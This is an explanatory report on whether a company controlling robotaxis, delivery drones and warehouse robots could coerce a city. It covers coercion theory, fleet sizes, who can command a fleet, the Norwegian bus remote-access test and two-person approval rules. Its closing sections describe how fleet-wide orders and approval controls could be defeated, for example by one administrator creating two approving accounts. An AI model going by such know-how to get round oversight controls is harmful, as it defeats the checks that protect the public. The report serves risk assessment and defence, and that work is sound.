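# Could Companies Use Their Fleets of Robots, Drones and Self-Driving Cars for Coercion?

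## What is being asked, and how a robot fleet works

A robot fleet is a group of machines, such as robotaxis (driverless taxis), delivery drones or warehouse robots, that one company directs through central software. In a hypothetical city of one million people and 2,400 police officers, a single company runs 1,000 robotaxis, 200 delivery drones and 500 warehouse and humanoid robots. At a hearing on the company's permit, a council member asks what would happen if the company turned its cars against the city.

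The question is a fair one for any organization that can move a thousand heavy objects through the streets at once, but it is hard to answer until its terms are defined. "Turned against" could mean anything from refusing to pick up passengers in one neighborhood to mounting weapons on the cars, and "the company" could mean its chief executive, a handful of engineers or somebody who has stolen their passwords.

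### Force, threats and ordinary bargaining

Coercion means getting someone to act, or to refrain from acting, by using force or by threatening harm or loss. Philosophers disagree about whether force belongs in that definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, writers from Thomas Aquinas to mid-twentieth-century legal theorists counted both force and threats as coercion. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick narrowed the term to threats. On his analysis, one person coerces another by threatening bad consequences for a certain act, if the other finds the threat credible and holds back at least partly because of it. Most later philosophers followed Nozick, but Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes force in the definition.

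The wider definition suits fleets better because a row of cars across a fire station's exit stops the fire engines whether or not anyone has made a demand. Nozick's definition also requires the threat to succeed, so a regulator would have no coercion to investigate until the city had given in.

Force and threats can achieve different things. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), pointed out that force can block, expel, seize or destroy without the other side's cooperation, but cannot make people do something that takes their own effort. The company's cars could close a bridge by force. Repealing a tax on robotaxi rides would require council members to vote for it, and the company could coerce them only with the prospect of harm that the vote would avert. Schelling also thought that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. If he was right, a company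 might coerce a city successfully without ever sending a car anywhere unusual.

A threat needs three things to work. Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists them for states that want to deter an attack: the ability to harm the other side, some chance of doing so, and a belief on the other side that it will escape the harm if it complies. People tend to forget the third. If a company threatens to block the streets however a city council votes, the council has no reason to vote the way the company wants. The threat also gives the council no reason to comply if it has no legal power to do what the company demands.

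For a company, the hard part seems to be making the threat credible. The courts can reach its offices, bank accounts and executives, and it would probably lose its permit and most of its customers if it carried out the threat. But as Fuhrmann notes, even a threat that is unlikely to be carried out may deter if the potential harm is great enough. Schelling observed that two drivers who meet at an intersection each threaten the other with a collision that would hurt both, and that this threat fails against an unmanned vehicle. An empty robotaxi has no driver to frighten, so the city would have to aim its counter-threat at the owner, who risks only property in a collision but much more in court.

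A bigger fleet doesn't guarantee more obedience either. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) reports in *The Art of Coercion* that the stronger party in disputes between states has got what it demanded only 36 percent of the time. For threats by the United States, estimates run from 18 to 31 percent. Pauly attributes this to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable also make its promise to hold back if the target complies less believable. A council that gave way on the tax would face the same company and the same thousand cars in the next dispute about parking. Percentages from disputes between states are a poor guide to how often a company would succeed, but the dilemma doesn't depend on the parties being states.

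Not all pressure is coercion, either. The usual test compares a proposal with a baseline, meaning what the other side could otherwise expect. A threat makes people worse off than the baseline, and an offer does not. Cutting off the electricity of a customer who refuses to pay is, on most views, ordinary commerce. In Alan Wertheimer's version of the test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, a proposal is coercive if it would leave people worse off than they *ought* to be, often by violating their rights, and gives them no reasonable choice but to give in. By that test, the company is bargaining hard if it says it will leave the city, with proper notice, should the council pass the tax. Abandoning passengers on the highway to make a point would be a threat.

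The difficult case is a company that has replaced a city's other transport. David Zimmerman, another philosopher, argued that even an offer can coerce if the person making it has actively kept the other side from finding something better. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, warns that economies of scale and network effects favor a few large operators, and that the risk of monopoly abuse rises if robotaxis drive other transport out of business. An announcement that service will stop on Monday could be bargaining in a city with buses but much closer to coercion in a city that has scrapped them, particularly if the company helped get them scrapped.

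### Capacity that nobody has used yet

Latent coercive capacity is the ability to coerce that a civilian fleet would give its controller if the fleet were put to a different use, whether or not anyone intends to do so. Nuclear policy has a closely related idea. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan defines the "nuclear latency" question as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to. A country without a bomb that enriches uranium for power stations can already make a bomb's most critical ingredient. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, estimates that such a country would need perhaps a few more months to build one.

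Technology adopted for its civilian benefits can also bring a latent capacity for other uses. *Latency* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, finds that membership of the regime, which promises countries access to civilian nuclear technology, also adds to their ability to build a weapon quickly. A city that licenses a thousand robotaxis to make its roads safer is in a similar position, because if the cars can drive themselves anywhere in town, somebody could send them all wherever they chose.

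States have gained influence from nuclear latency without building weapons. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that an armed attack on Yugoslavia would lead it to make nuclear weapons, and added that the choice depended least of all on Yugoslavia. But Fuhrmann also stresses that such hints are dangerous for the state that makes them, because they can provoke a preventive strike, and that latency works best for countries that show restraint. A company that hinted at what its cars could do would presumably risk losing its permit, much as a state risks a preventive strike.

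The comparison fails in two ways. A nuclear-latent state has to build something before it can carry out a nuclear attack, whereas a robotaxi fleet could already obstruct a road. A bomb also requires a scarce material that inspectors can look for, and a fleet has no single ingredient of that kind. Even with that advantage for inspectors, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, argued in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency* that the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program left the underlying problem of national enrichment unsolved. Specialists whose discussion appears in the Wilson Center's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* could not agree on how precise a definition of latency they needed, and they recognized that it is hard to measure, which is unlikely to be easier for fleets. Sagan's way of putting the question does carry over, so we can ask how long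 the change would take, starting from what the company already has.

### What a controller might do, and who the controller might be

The mildest abuse is to withhold or misuse the fleet's normal service. The company might stop serving a district, close its critics' accounts or let a hospital's deliveries run late. It could do this with controls that already exist for good reasons. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, explains in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, that it may deactivate the accounts of riders who harass others and that it temporarily reduces its presence near events such as parades.

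Re-tasking means giving machines new orders or new software, without changing their hardware, so that they serve another purpose. Passenger cars could park across a depot gate, and delivery drones could hover over a demonstration. The line between re-tasking and ordinary service is blurry. In the software, an order to send every car to a street, which is not routine, may look much like a routine traffic-management order to send every car away from it.

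Conversion means physically altering a machine so that it can do something new, for example by adding a weapon. It is slower than re-tasking and harder to hide because each machine has to be altered individually, which takes parts, workshops and people willing to do the work.

Several parties might try to use a fleet for coercion. The leaders of the company that runs the fleet day to day, called the operator, could order it, or a faction of staff with the right access could act without them. The manufacturer is often a different firm and may keep remote access to the machines after selling them. Waymo, for example, has bought its base vehicles from Chrysler, Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*. A government could commandeer the fleet under emergency powers or by pressuring the owner, and an intruder could break into the fleet's systems.

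This report is mainly about the company itself, acting through its leaders. Passwords, locked depots and encrypted connections are mostly meant to keep other people out, and the company already has access. The report also covers other parties where they would change the answer.

### One ride and one delivery

A robotaxi rider sets a pickup point in an app, and the fleet software picks a car. This software is the central system that assigns tasks and routes to the machines and monitors them. A Waymo car arrives with the rider's initials on a rooftop display and unlocks through the app or when it detects the rider nearby. The rider presses a button to start the trip.

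From then on the car drives itself, using an onboard system of sensors, computers and software. Every car in the fleet has roughly the same system, so in a sense, as *Regulating Robotaxis* puts it, all of one company's robotaxis have the same driver. This is very different from a taxi firm with a thousand human drivers, any of whom could refuse an order.

A Waymo car stays within a geofence, a boundary in software that it will not cross. California regulators approve the outer limits in that state, but Waymo reserves the right to adjust the operating area within them "for some or all of its AVs at various times". When one car encounters an unplanned road closure, Waymo can also quickly route the rest of the fleet around it.

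Suppose our car reaches a construction site where the layout of the cones is unclear. It sends a question to a remote assistant, a person who can see its camera feeds and a 3D view of its surroundings. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes replies that range from confirming which lane the cones close to proposing a path. The onboard software weighs the reply and may reject it. This is called remote assistance, which differs from remote driving, where a person steers the car from a distance.

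People disagree about how firm that line is. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo does have remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. Waymo says that in very limited circumstances, such as getting a car off a freeway lane, some of its US-based staff can move the car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance. Baidu, a Chinese operator, uses remote driving on freeways as needed. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that members of Congress have also asked where the staff are located. Some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines.

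The number of assistants matters more to the council member's question than what they are called. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio the example city would have about 23, who could not steer a thousand cars even if they wanted to. Their absence might still cause problems. In late 2023 the cars of Cruise, a former competitor, needed human help every four to five miles. If nobody answered the requests of a fleet that dependent, cars would soon be standing in the road.

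The company uses other channels to send orders to every car at once. Its fleet software sets destinations and boundaries. Over-the-air updates, which are new software sent wirelessly, can change how the cars behave. After a difficult trip, engineers may adjust the driving system, test the change in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and then install it across the fleet.

Drone delivery works in much the same way. When a customer orders a prescription, the fleet software checks the weather, distance and battery levels, and picks a drone. A worker or an automatic station loads the parcel. The drone flies a planned route by itself, inside a geofence that keeps it away from places such as airports. It then typically lowers the parcel on a line or lands with it, and returns to charge. A remote supervisor may watch several drones at once and can hold, recall or land any of them.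 A drone in trouble can't pull over and wait as a robotaxi can, because it can stay in the air only as long as its battery lasts.

### The order of the judgment

Each answer narrows the next: there is little point in asking who would notice an attack that the machines cannot carry out. Someone assessing a real fleet would have to ask:

1. How many machines are there, and what can they physically do, both as they stand and under new orders?
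2. Who can command all of them at once?
3. What would it take to convert them, in time, parts and willing people?
4. Which technical and legal limits bind the owner, and which bind only outsiders?
5. Who outside the company would notice a change of use, and how soon?
6. Would the result be meaningful power, with a threat the city believes and a demand it can meet, after counting what the city and the state could do in return?

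## Counting the machines and what they can physically do

Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026. The robotaxis are more relevant to a city council worried about coercion, because they can drive to city hall, while the warehouse robots can't leave the warehouse. A useful count therefore includes the machines that are close enough to matter and that the company could use at the same time, along with what each can do.

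### How many robotaxis there are

Robotaxi fleets are growing so fast that any count needs a date. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 and reports a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) mentions a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. An assessor should leave planned vehicles out of the count.

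The best count of Tesla's driverless vehicles comes from a regulator in Texas, where a new law requires companies to register such vehicles with the state. *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026) describes the register as the public's first accurate view of how many there are. On 17 November 2026 it listed 1,507 vehicles from Tesla and 1,321 from Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Of the Teslas, 773 were Cybercabs, the company's two-seat robotaxi. Nine days later Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs registered, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026), so its total was about 1,840 if nothing else had changed.

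Some registered cars may not be in service. Riders had logged only 518 of those 1,107 Cybercabs, though the rest may have been parked, or riders may not have come across them yet. Hale also points out that Texas lets Tesla keep its own list, so the regulator's number ultimately comes from the company. Even so, the register is the better measure of latent capacity, since a car that has yet to carry a passenger may still be able to drive. The number in service is more useful for estimating how many cars the company could send out immediately.

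Chinese operators disclose their fleet sizes to investors. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to Pony AI's stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide has a global fleet of about 4,100 vehicles, according to WeRide's filing, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). That total is slightly larger than Waymo's, but only about 2,300 of the vehicles are robotaxis. The other driverless vehicles include buses and street sweepers. Outside China, WeRide mostly supplies the technology and remote support while local partners pay for the cars and run them, so adding up every company's total could count some cars twice.

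Baidu's Apollo Go fleet is harder to count. An AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone, but that figure is for late 2024. The fleet's size can also be estimated from the distance it drives. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, according to state data cited in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles at the start of September, based on figures in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), which works out to around 170 miles per car per day. At that rate, Baidu would need about 1,300 cars to cover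 its distance, and more if its cars spend longer parked.

| Operator | Robotaxis | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | October 2026 | press report, DiMauro |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | company filing, Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300 | 31 October 2026 | company filing, WeRide |
| Tesla | 1,507 (Texas only) | 17 November 2026 | state register, IT之家 |
| Baidu Apollo Go | roughly 1,300 or more | third quarter of 2026 | estimate from distance driven |
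| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | 332 | December 2025 | vehicles in a US software recall |

National totals are a poor guide to how many robotaxis operate in any one city. In September, Waymo had more than 900 cars in about 120 square miles of Los Angeles, or seven or eight per square mile. In Phoenix it had about 500 cars in 350 square miles, fewer than two per square mile. These densities can change quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took a week.

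The shape of the service area matters too, because cars that a geofence keeps in two separate zones are effectively two smaller fleets. Pony.ai used to run two zones in Guangzhou and has now joined them into one of more than 1,000 square kilometers.

### Mass, reach and running time

The next table gives rounded figures from manufacturers' specifications for a few common machines. Most of the figures date from before 2026, and companies change their models often, so anyone assessing a real fleet should ask for the current data sheets.

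| Machine | Mass | Speed | Payload | Range or running time | Main sensors | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace | 2.2 tonnes | highway speeds | 4 passengers | about 240 miles | cameras, radar, lidar (laser ranging) | roads inside its geofence |
| Wing delivery drone | 5 kg | 65 mph | 1.1 kg | about 6 miles out and back | cameras, satellite positioning | open ground near its base |
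| Amazon MK30 delivery drone | 35 kg | 65 mph | 2.3 kg | about 7 miles out and back | cameras, satellite positioning | open ground near its base |
| Amazon Hercules warehouse robot | over 100 kg | 3 mph | 570 kg | frequent short charges | cameras that read floor markers | a marked warehouse floor |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 35 kg | 4.5 mph | 2–3 kg per arm | about 2 hours | depth camera, lidar | most places a person can walk |
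| Boston Dynamics Spot (four-legged) | 33 kg | 3.5 mph | 14 kg | about 90 minutes | cameras on all sides | stairs and rough ground |

Of these machines, only the car is heavy. At 30 mph it has more than ten times the kinetic energy of Amazon's drone at cruising speed, and once it has stopped, a few people can't easily push it aside. But it needs roads, and steps or a row of bollards will keep it out. The Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), so a police officer can't get in and drive it away. Waymo's Jaguars still have pedals and a steering wheel.

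A delivery drone can fly over fences and traffic to almost any address within a few miles of its base, but it carries very little. Zipline's newer model can carry about 3.6 kilograms, and Meituan's drones in Chinese cities carry a meal or two. A small payload can still be dangerous, since armies use armed drones of similar size, but a delivery drone would have to be modified to carry a weapon.

A Hercules warehouse robot can lift more than half a tonne, but it navigates by markers on the floor, so it couldn't find its way along a sidewalk. Some newer models don't need the markers, but they still need a smooth floor and a charger nearby.

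Humanoids may be the hardest to judge. They can in principle go where people go and use anything made for human hands, including door handles and car keys. For now they are slow, and most are weak. Figure's second-generation humanoid can carry about 20 kilograms and runs for around five hours. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can lift 50 kilograms and runs for about four hours, but it can change its own battery, so battery life limits it only when it is away from its charging station.

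### What the fleet depends on

A robotaxi with a 240-mile range that drives 170 miles a day uses about 70 percent of its battery. A thousand such cars need the equivalent of 700 full charges a day, mostly at depots, where staff also clean and repair them. If a utility cut off the depots' power, normal driving would stop within a day or two. But a parked car uses very little power, so the fleet could stay in place much longer than it could keep driving. Drones depend on their bases far more than robotaxis depend on depots, because they have to return after almost every trip.

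Robotaxis also depend on people, though less than they used to. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Cruise's cars needed help far more often in 2023, though the two companies may have counted slightly different things. A thousand cars with Waymo's rate and mileage would make about 830 such stops a day, or 35 an hour, which the 23 assistants in the example city could probably handle.

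### Totals that mislead

Amazon's million robots work in more than 300 buildings in several countries, an average of about 3,300 per building. The announcement counted robots that Amazon had deployed, so some may no longer be in use. None could help block a street. The total is more relevant to a different threat, because a company could delay many deliveries by switching off the robots in a region's warehouses. Even for that threat, the number of local households and pharmacies that rely on those warehouses is a better measure.

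Drone companies tend to advertise how many deliveries they have made. By January 2026, Zipline had made more than two million and Wing more than 750,000. These totals are a poor guide to how many drones could be in the air at once. A hundred drones making 20 deliveries a day would complete 730,000 in a year, the same as a thousand drones making two a day.

The usual figure for humanoids is the number a manufacturer has built or shipped. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, and Agibot, another Chinese manufacturer, built its 5,000th that December. Many of these robots went to universities, laboratories and other companies, so they form a single fleet only if the manufacturer can still command them after the sale. Production targets are even less reliable. Elon Musk wanted Tesla to build thousands of its Optimus humanoids in 2025, but said in January 2026 that the robots were not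 yet doing significant work in its factories.

### The example city in numbers

The example city has 1,000 robotaxis for a million people, about four times as many per resident as Waymo now has in the San Francisco metropolitan area. If Waymo does grow fivefold by the end of 2027, that ratio will look ordinary.

The city has 2,400 police officers and 0.4 robotaxis per officer. This ratio overstates how many officers are available relative to cars, because it counts everyone on the payroll and police work in shifts. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires about five officers once leave and training are included, so roughly 480 are on duty at any moment. Cars don't work shifts, although some are always charging or under repair. The table below assumes that 80 percent of the machines are usable at a given time and that each drone carries 2.3 kilograms.

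| | On the books | Available at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 1,000 | 800 |
| Police officers | 2,400 | 480 |
| Robotaxis per officer | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Delivery drones | 200 | 160 |
| Total drone payload per sortie | 460 kg | 370 kg |

The ratio of cars to officers has reversed. It gives an idea of how thinly the police would be spread if every stopped car needed someone to attend to it. It can't predict who would win a confrontation, because it compares cars that can't arrest anyone with officers who can't tow them. If miles are a fair guide, nearly 400 of the 800 available cars would also be empty at a typical moment, since 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard.

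The drones could carry much less. If all 200 took off together, they would carry 460 kilograms, roughly the load of one full car. The total would be 220 kilograms with Wing's smaller drone and about 730 with Zipline's. Repeated flights would carry more over a day, but each one would start from a base that the police could find.

How much the 500 warehouse and humanoid robots could physically do depends almost entirely on how many are humanoids. If 450 are warehouse robots, only 50 machines can walk out of the building, and most of those would need recharging within a few hours.

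The assumptions about how many cars and officers are available matter most. If only half the cars were usable, there would be about one per officer on duty. If the police called in everyone off duty and 2,000 officers turned up, the 800 cars would be back to 0.4 per officer. Calling officers in takes hours, but software can send every car a new destination almost at once, so the company's advantage in numbers would be greatest at the start. It would have that advantage only if someone could give an order to all 800 cars together.

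## Finding out who can command the whole fleet

A company's organization chart is a poor guide to who can command its fleet, because a night-shift manager may be able to redirect every robotaxi in the city while the chief executive may have no login for the fleet software. An assessor has to start from each kind of order and trace it back to the people who can issue it.

The most important orders are those that assign destinations, stop the machines, change the boundaries they operate within or install new software. For each one, the assessor should ask how many machines it can affect, because power over one car is very different from the same power over the whole fleet. If the company that runs the fleet didn't build it, the assessor also needs to know who can overrule the local operator.

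In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo could change the limits on its cars everywhere, but the state could change them only within California, and only by giving the company an order.

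The table sets out who usually holds each power over a whole fleet. Contracts can alter almost any entry.

| Party | Assign destinations | Stop machines | Change boundaries | Sign and release software | Override the local operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | yes | yes | yes, within its permit | only if it develops the software | not applicable |
| Manufacturer | rarely, unless it also runs the fleet | sometimes, through remote access | sometimes, through updates | yes, for the parts it supplies | possibly, if updates need no local approval |
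| Software supplier | yes, if it hosts the fleet software | usually | usually | yes | often |
| Cloud or mobile network provider | no | indirectly, by cutting the connection | no | no, unless it controls the signing keys | no |
| Authorities | by ordering the operator | by suspending a permit, or car by car on the street | yes, by law | no, though they can demand a fix | in law, but not in the software |

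The software supplier is easy to overlook. WeRide's partners outside China, for example, may hold the permit but be unable to redirect their own cars without WeRide's help.

Police have the least control over a fleet as a whole. In Austin in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, then got in and drove it away. The incident took less than three minutes, but the officer moved only one car. Hand signals don't always work either. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November partly because they had failed to stay stopped in response to hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

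### What the remote staff can do

Most public argument about command has concerned remote assistants. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about them to seven American companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office. The companies were more forthcoming about where the assistants work and whether they can drive the vehicles.

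| Company | Where its remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | no |
| May Mobility | Michigan | no |
| Motional | Nevada | no |
| Nuro | United States | no |
| Tesla | Texas and California | yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | no, but some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph |
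| Zoox | United States | no |

These are the companies' own accounts. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can remotely control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator. Waymo told Markey that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

Tesla's remote staff have wider powers. Tesla's reply lists commands for nudging a car forward or backward, locking its doors, rebooting its systems and changing its destination. For coercion, the power to change a car's destination seems more important than the power to drive it remotely at 10 mph, which most concerned Markey's office. Someone steering remotely can move one car slowly for a short distance, whereas a car given a new destination will drive itself there at normal speed while that person redirects the next one. Tesla says that its staff can't connect to cars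 at will, because internal software assigns staff to cars that need help. If so, the assessor should ask who controls that software.

Waymo was the only company to say how many assistants it had on duty, about 70 worldwide. About half are in the Philippines, where they work through vendors under Waymo's supervision. If the number on duty is still 70, the recalled fleet of 4,488 would have one assistant for every 64 cars, up from 43 cars in February. Waymo may have hired more people since then, although it expects its cars to need less help per mile as they improve.

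The example city's cars make about 35 requests for help an hour. If assistants trying to take over the fleet could advise only the cars that asked, they would need nearly a day to reach 800 of them, even if no car asked twice, and somebody would surely have noticed by then.

More remote staff wouldn't necessarily make a takeover easier. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that remote operators at WeRide, like those at Baidu, can drive the cars themselves. At the old Chinese ratio, the example city would have about 333 operators. If each could steer one car at a time, all of them would have to cooperate to move 333 cars at once.

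The onboard software can reject bad advice, but it doesn't always do so. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that federal investigators found a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Even if the check worked perfectly, it would only test whether the car's path is safe, and a car that drives carefully to a fire station and parks across the exit may pass.

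Waymo says its cars will look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection with remote staff, and Nuro's vehicles come to a safe state if they lose their connection completely. A mobile network provider could therefore stop much of a fleet, but it couldn't choose where the cars went.

None of Markey's 14 questions asked who could send an order to every vehicle at once.

### Central coordination in Amazon's warehouses

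Warehouse robots constantly take orders from a central system. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, describes a warehouse floor as a network of marked locations where a central coordinator assigns tasks, such as carrying a shelf of goods from one location to another. At each step, a robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. With hundreds of robots on a floor, small delays can build into traffic jams and deadlocks.

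DeepFleet is a set of four AI models that predict this traffic. Amazon trained them on records from hundreds of thousands of robots, then tested how well they predicted the next 60 seconds on seven floors excluded from the training data. The best model estimated the share of time that robots lose to congestion with an error of 3.4 percent.

Amazon announced that DeepFleet would coordinate the movement of robots across its warehouses and cut their travel time by 10 percent. The DeepFleet paper describes forecasting, and mentions using the models for more than simulation only as an eventual hope. An assessor should distinguish forecasting from coordination, because only a system that coordinates robots can direct where they go.

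The paper also doesn't describe a single dispatcher for Amazon's million robots. Each floor has to coordinate its own fleet, so someone who misused one floor's coordinator would presumably affect only that floor. Someone who could change the software that many floors share might affect hundreds of them, and may well work in a different state from the example city.

### Two buses inside a mountain

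A Norwegian test shows how an operator can find out whether someone else has access to its fleet. Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, took two electric buses into a mine at Sandvika to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. A photograph in Newsday shows the test under way on 14 August 2025. Specialists from the telecoms company Telenor and the University of South-Eastern Norway helped, according to Bus-News.

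Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports tests of whether the cameras on two buses could send pictures to anyone outside, and whether a manufacturer could reach a bus's controls through its internet connection. The cameras had no internet connection on either bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, which largely ruled out the manufacturer reaching its controls that way.

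Yutong had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, over the mobile network and through a Romanian SIM card. That access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. The experts also found security flaws in a Chinese software update platform that counts Yutong among its clients. The platform's provider has since fixed them, but an assessor would have to ask about that company too.

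Ruter found no way to drive the buses remotely and no sign that anyone had misused the access. Its statement doesn't mention anyone stopping a bus through the connection. Press reports were sometimes less careful. The Associated Press's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opens by reporting that the manufacturer "could remotely turn them off" and gives Ruter's qualifier, "in theory", later.

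Access of this kind may give less control than it seems to. A diagnostic connection may only report a battery's temperature, and even one that can cut the power doesn't let anyone steer. Yutong could perhaps have stranded Ruter's hundred or so Yutong buses wherever they were, which would have been a serious disruption, but it couldn't have lined them up across a bridge.

The opposite mistake is to take a company's denial as proof that the access doesn't exist. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* reports that Yutong called remote control or deactivation from China technically impossible. Yutong said that the unit that handles the data connection has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates require the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort functions, user interfaces and diagnostic software.

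Yutong and Ruter agree about steering and braking but disagree about whether the buses can be deactivated remotely, because a bus without power can't move, however its accelerator is wired. RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026) reports that a British inquiry, which ended in January 2026, agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage. Yutong's claim about approval needs a separate test. An approval rule in a contract can't physically stop an update, so someone would have to send an unapproved update to an isolated bus and see whether it installed.

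The word "control" causes much of the confusion. Movia, a Danish transport company, said the Norwegian findings showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. That seems right if control means driving the bus, but it doesn't rule out that one of them could stop it.

Ruter's remedies were narrower than some governments' bans on foreign suppliers. The Yutong bus had little integration between its systems and only one outside connection, so staff could isolate it by removing its SIM card. Ruter also began delaying incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the bus. It is developing firewalls to keep control local and has tightened its requirements for future purchases. Singapore went further with its public buses, which authorized staff must update on site by cable.

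These remedies will be harder to apply to robotaxis. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, warned that even the next generation of buses will be more integrated and harder to protect with firewalls. In a robotaxi, the software that receives updates also steers, and removing the SIM card would end the service. Ruter was also a separate company from Yutong, so it had good reason to look for unwanted access. Where one company both develops the software and runs the cars, nobody has that incentive unless a regulator or a customer creates it.

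### How many people a fleet-wide order takes

For each way of sending orders to the machines, an assessor can find the smallest group of people who could command the whole fleet. Suppose that in the example city one shift manager can redirect all the cars from a desk, while changing their software takes four people. The cars install only updates with valid digital signatures, which are made with secret codes called signing keys. One engineer writes the update, another reviews it, and two people in different departments each hold one of the two keys needed to sign it. The smallest group for the fleet is still one person, because anybody planning to misuse the cars would choose the shift manager's route.

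The company could require a second person to approve any order that moves more than, say, 50 cars. Commanding that many cars would then take two people, but the company would respond more slowly to a gas leak or a flood. One compromise is to let a single manager send cars away from a place but require two to gather them in one. Emergency stops are harder to restrict because one person should probably be able to halt a fleet with a dangerous fault, but stopping 800 cars in traffic would also create a blockade.

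Two-person rules also fail if one person can act as both people. An administrator who can create accounts might create two and use the second to approve an order from the first. The same problem arises when signing keys officially belong to different departments but sit on a server that one administrator controls. The assessor should count people rather than accounts or keys, and include anyone who can change the rules. Some companies already separate duties in this way for remote assistance. Motional told Markey that it does, and Waymo said that its assistants can't alter the system that controls which tools each of them may use. We can't tell from either statement how many people it takes to redirect a fleet.

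An order is less likely to go ahead if it needs more people, because any of them might refuse. If each person had an independent 30 percent chance of refusing, an order that needed one person would go ahead 70 percent of the time, and one that needed four would go ahead 24 percent of the time. The 30 percent figure is made up, and real refusals aren't independent, because colleagues share a boss and the boss can choose whom to ask. Some helpers may also not know what they are helping with. An engineer who reviews a change to the parking rules could easily take it for routine work, so an order that takes four people to carry out may need only one who understands its purpose.

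Logs increase the number of people needed to hide an order, though not the number needed to send it, provided that the people who sent it can't edit the record. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions weekly, which is reasonable for catching poor work but much too slow for a blockade that forms in 20 minutes. An automatic alert to someone outside the operations team would be more useful.

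All these controls work better against a rogue employee than against the company's leaders, who can rewrite the rules, reassign the keys and replace anyone who objects. A second key would constrain the leaders only if somebody outside the company held it, or if the rules gave an outsider a say in updates. Even so, each extra person the leaders need might refuse or call a reporter.

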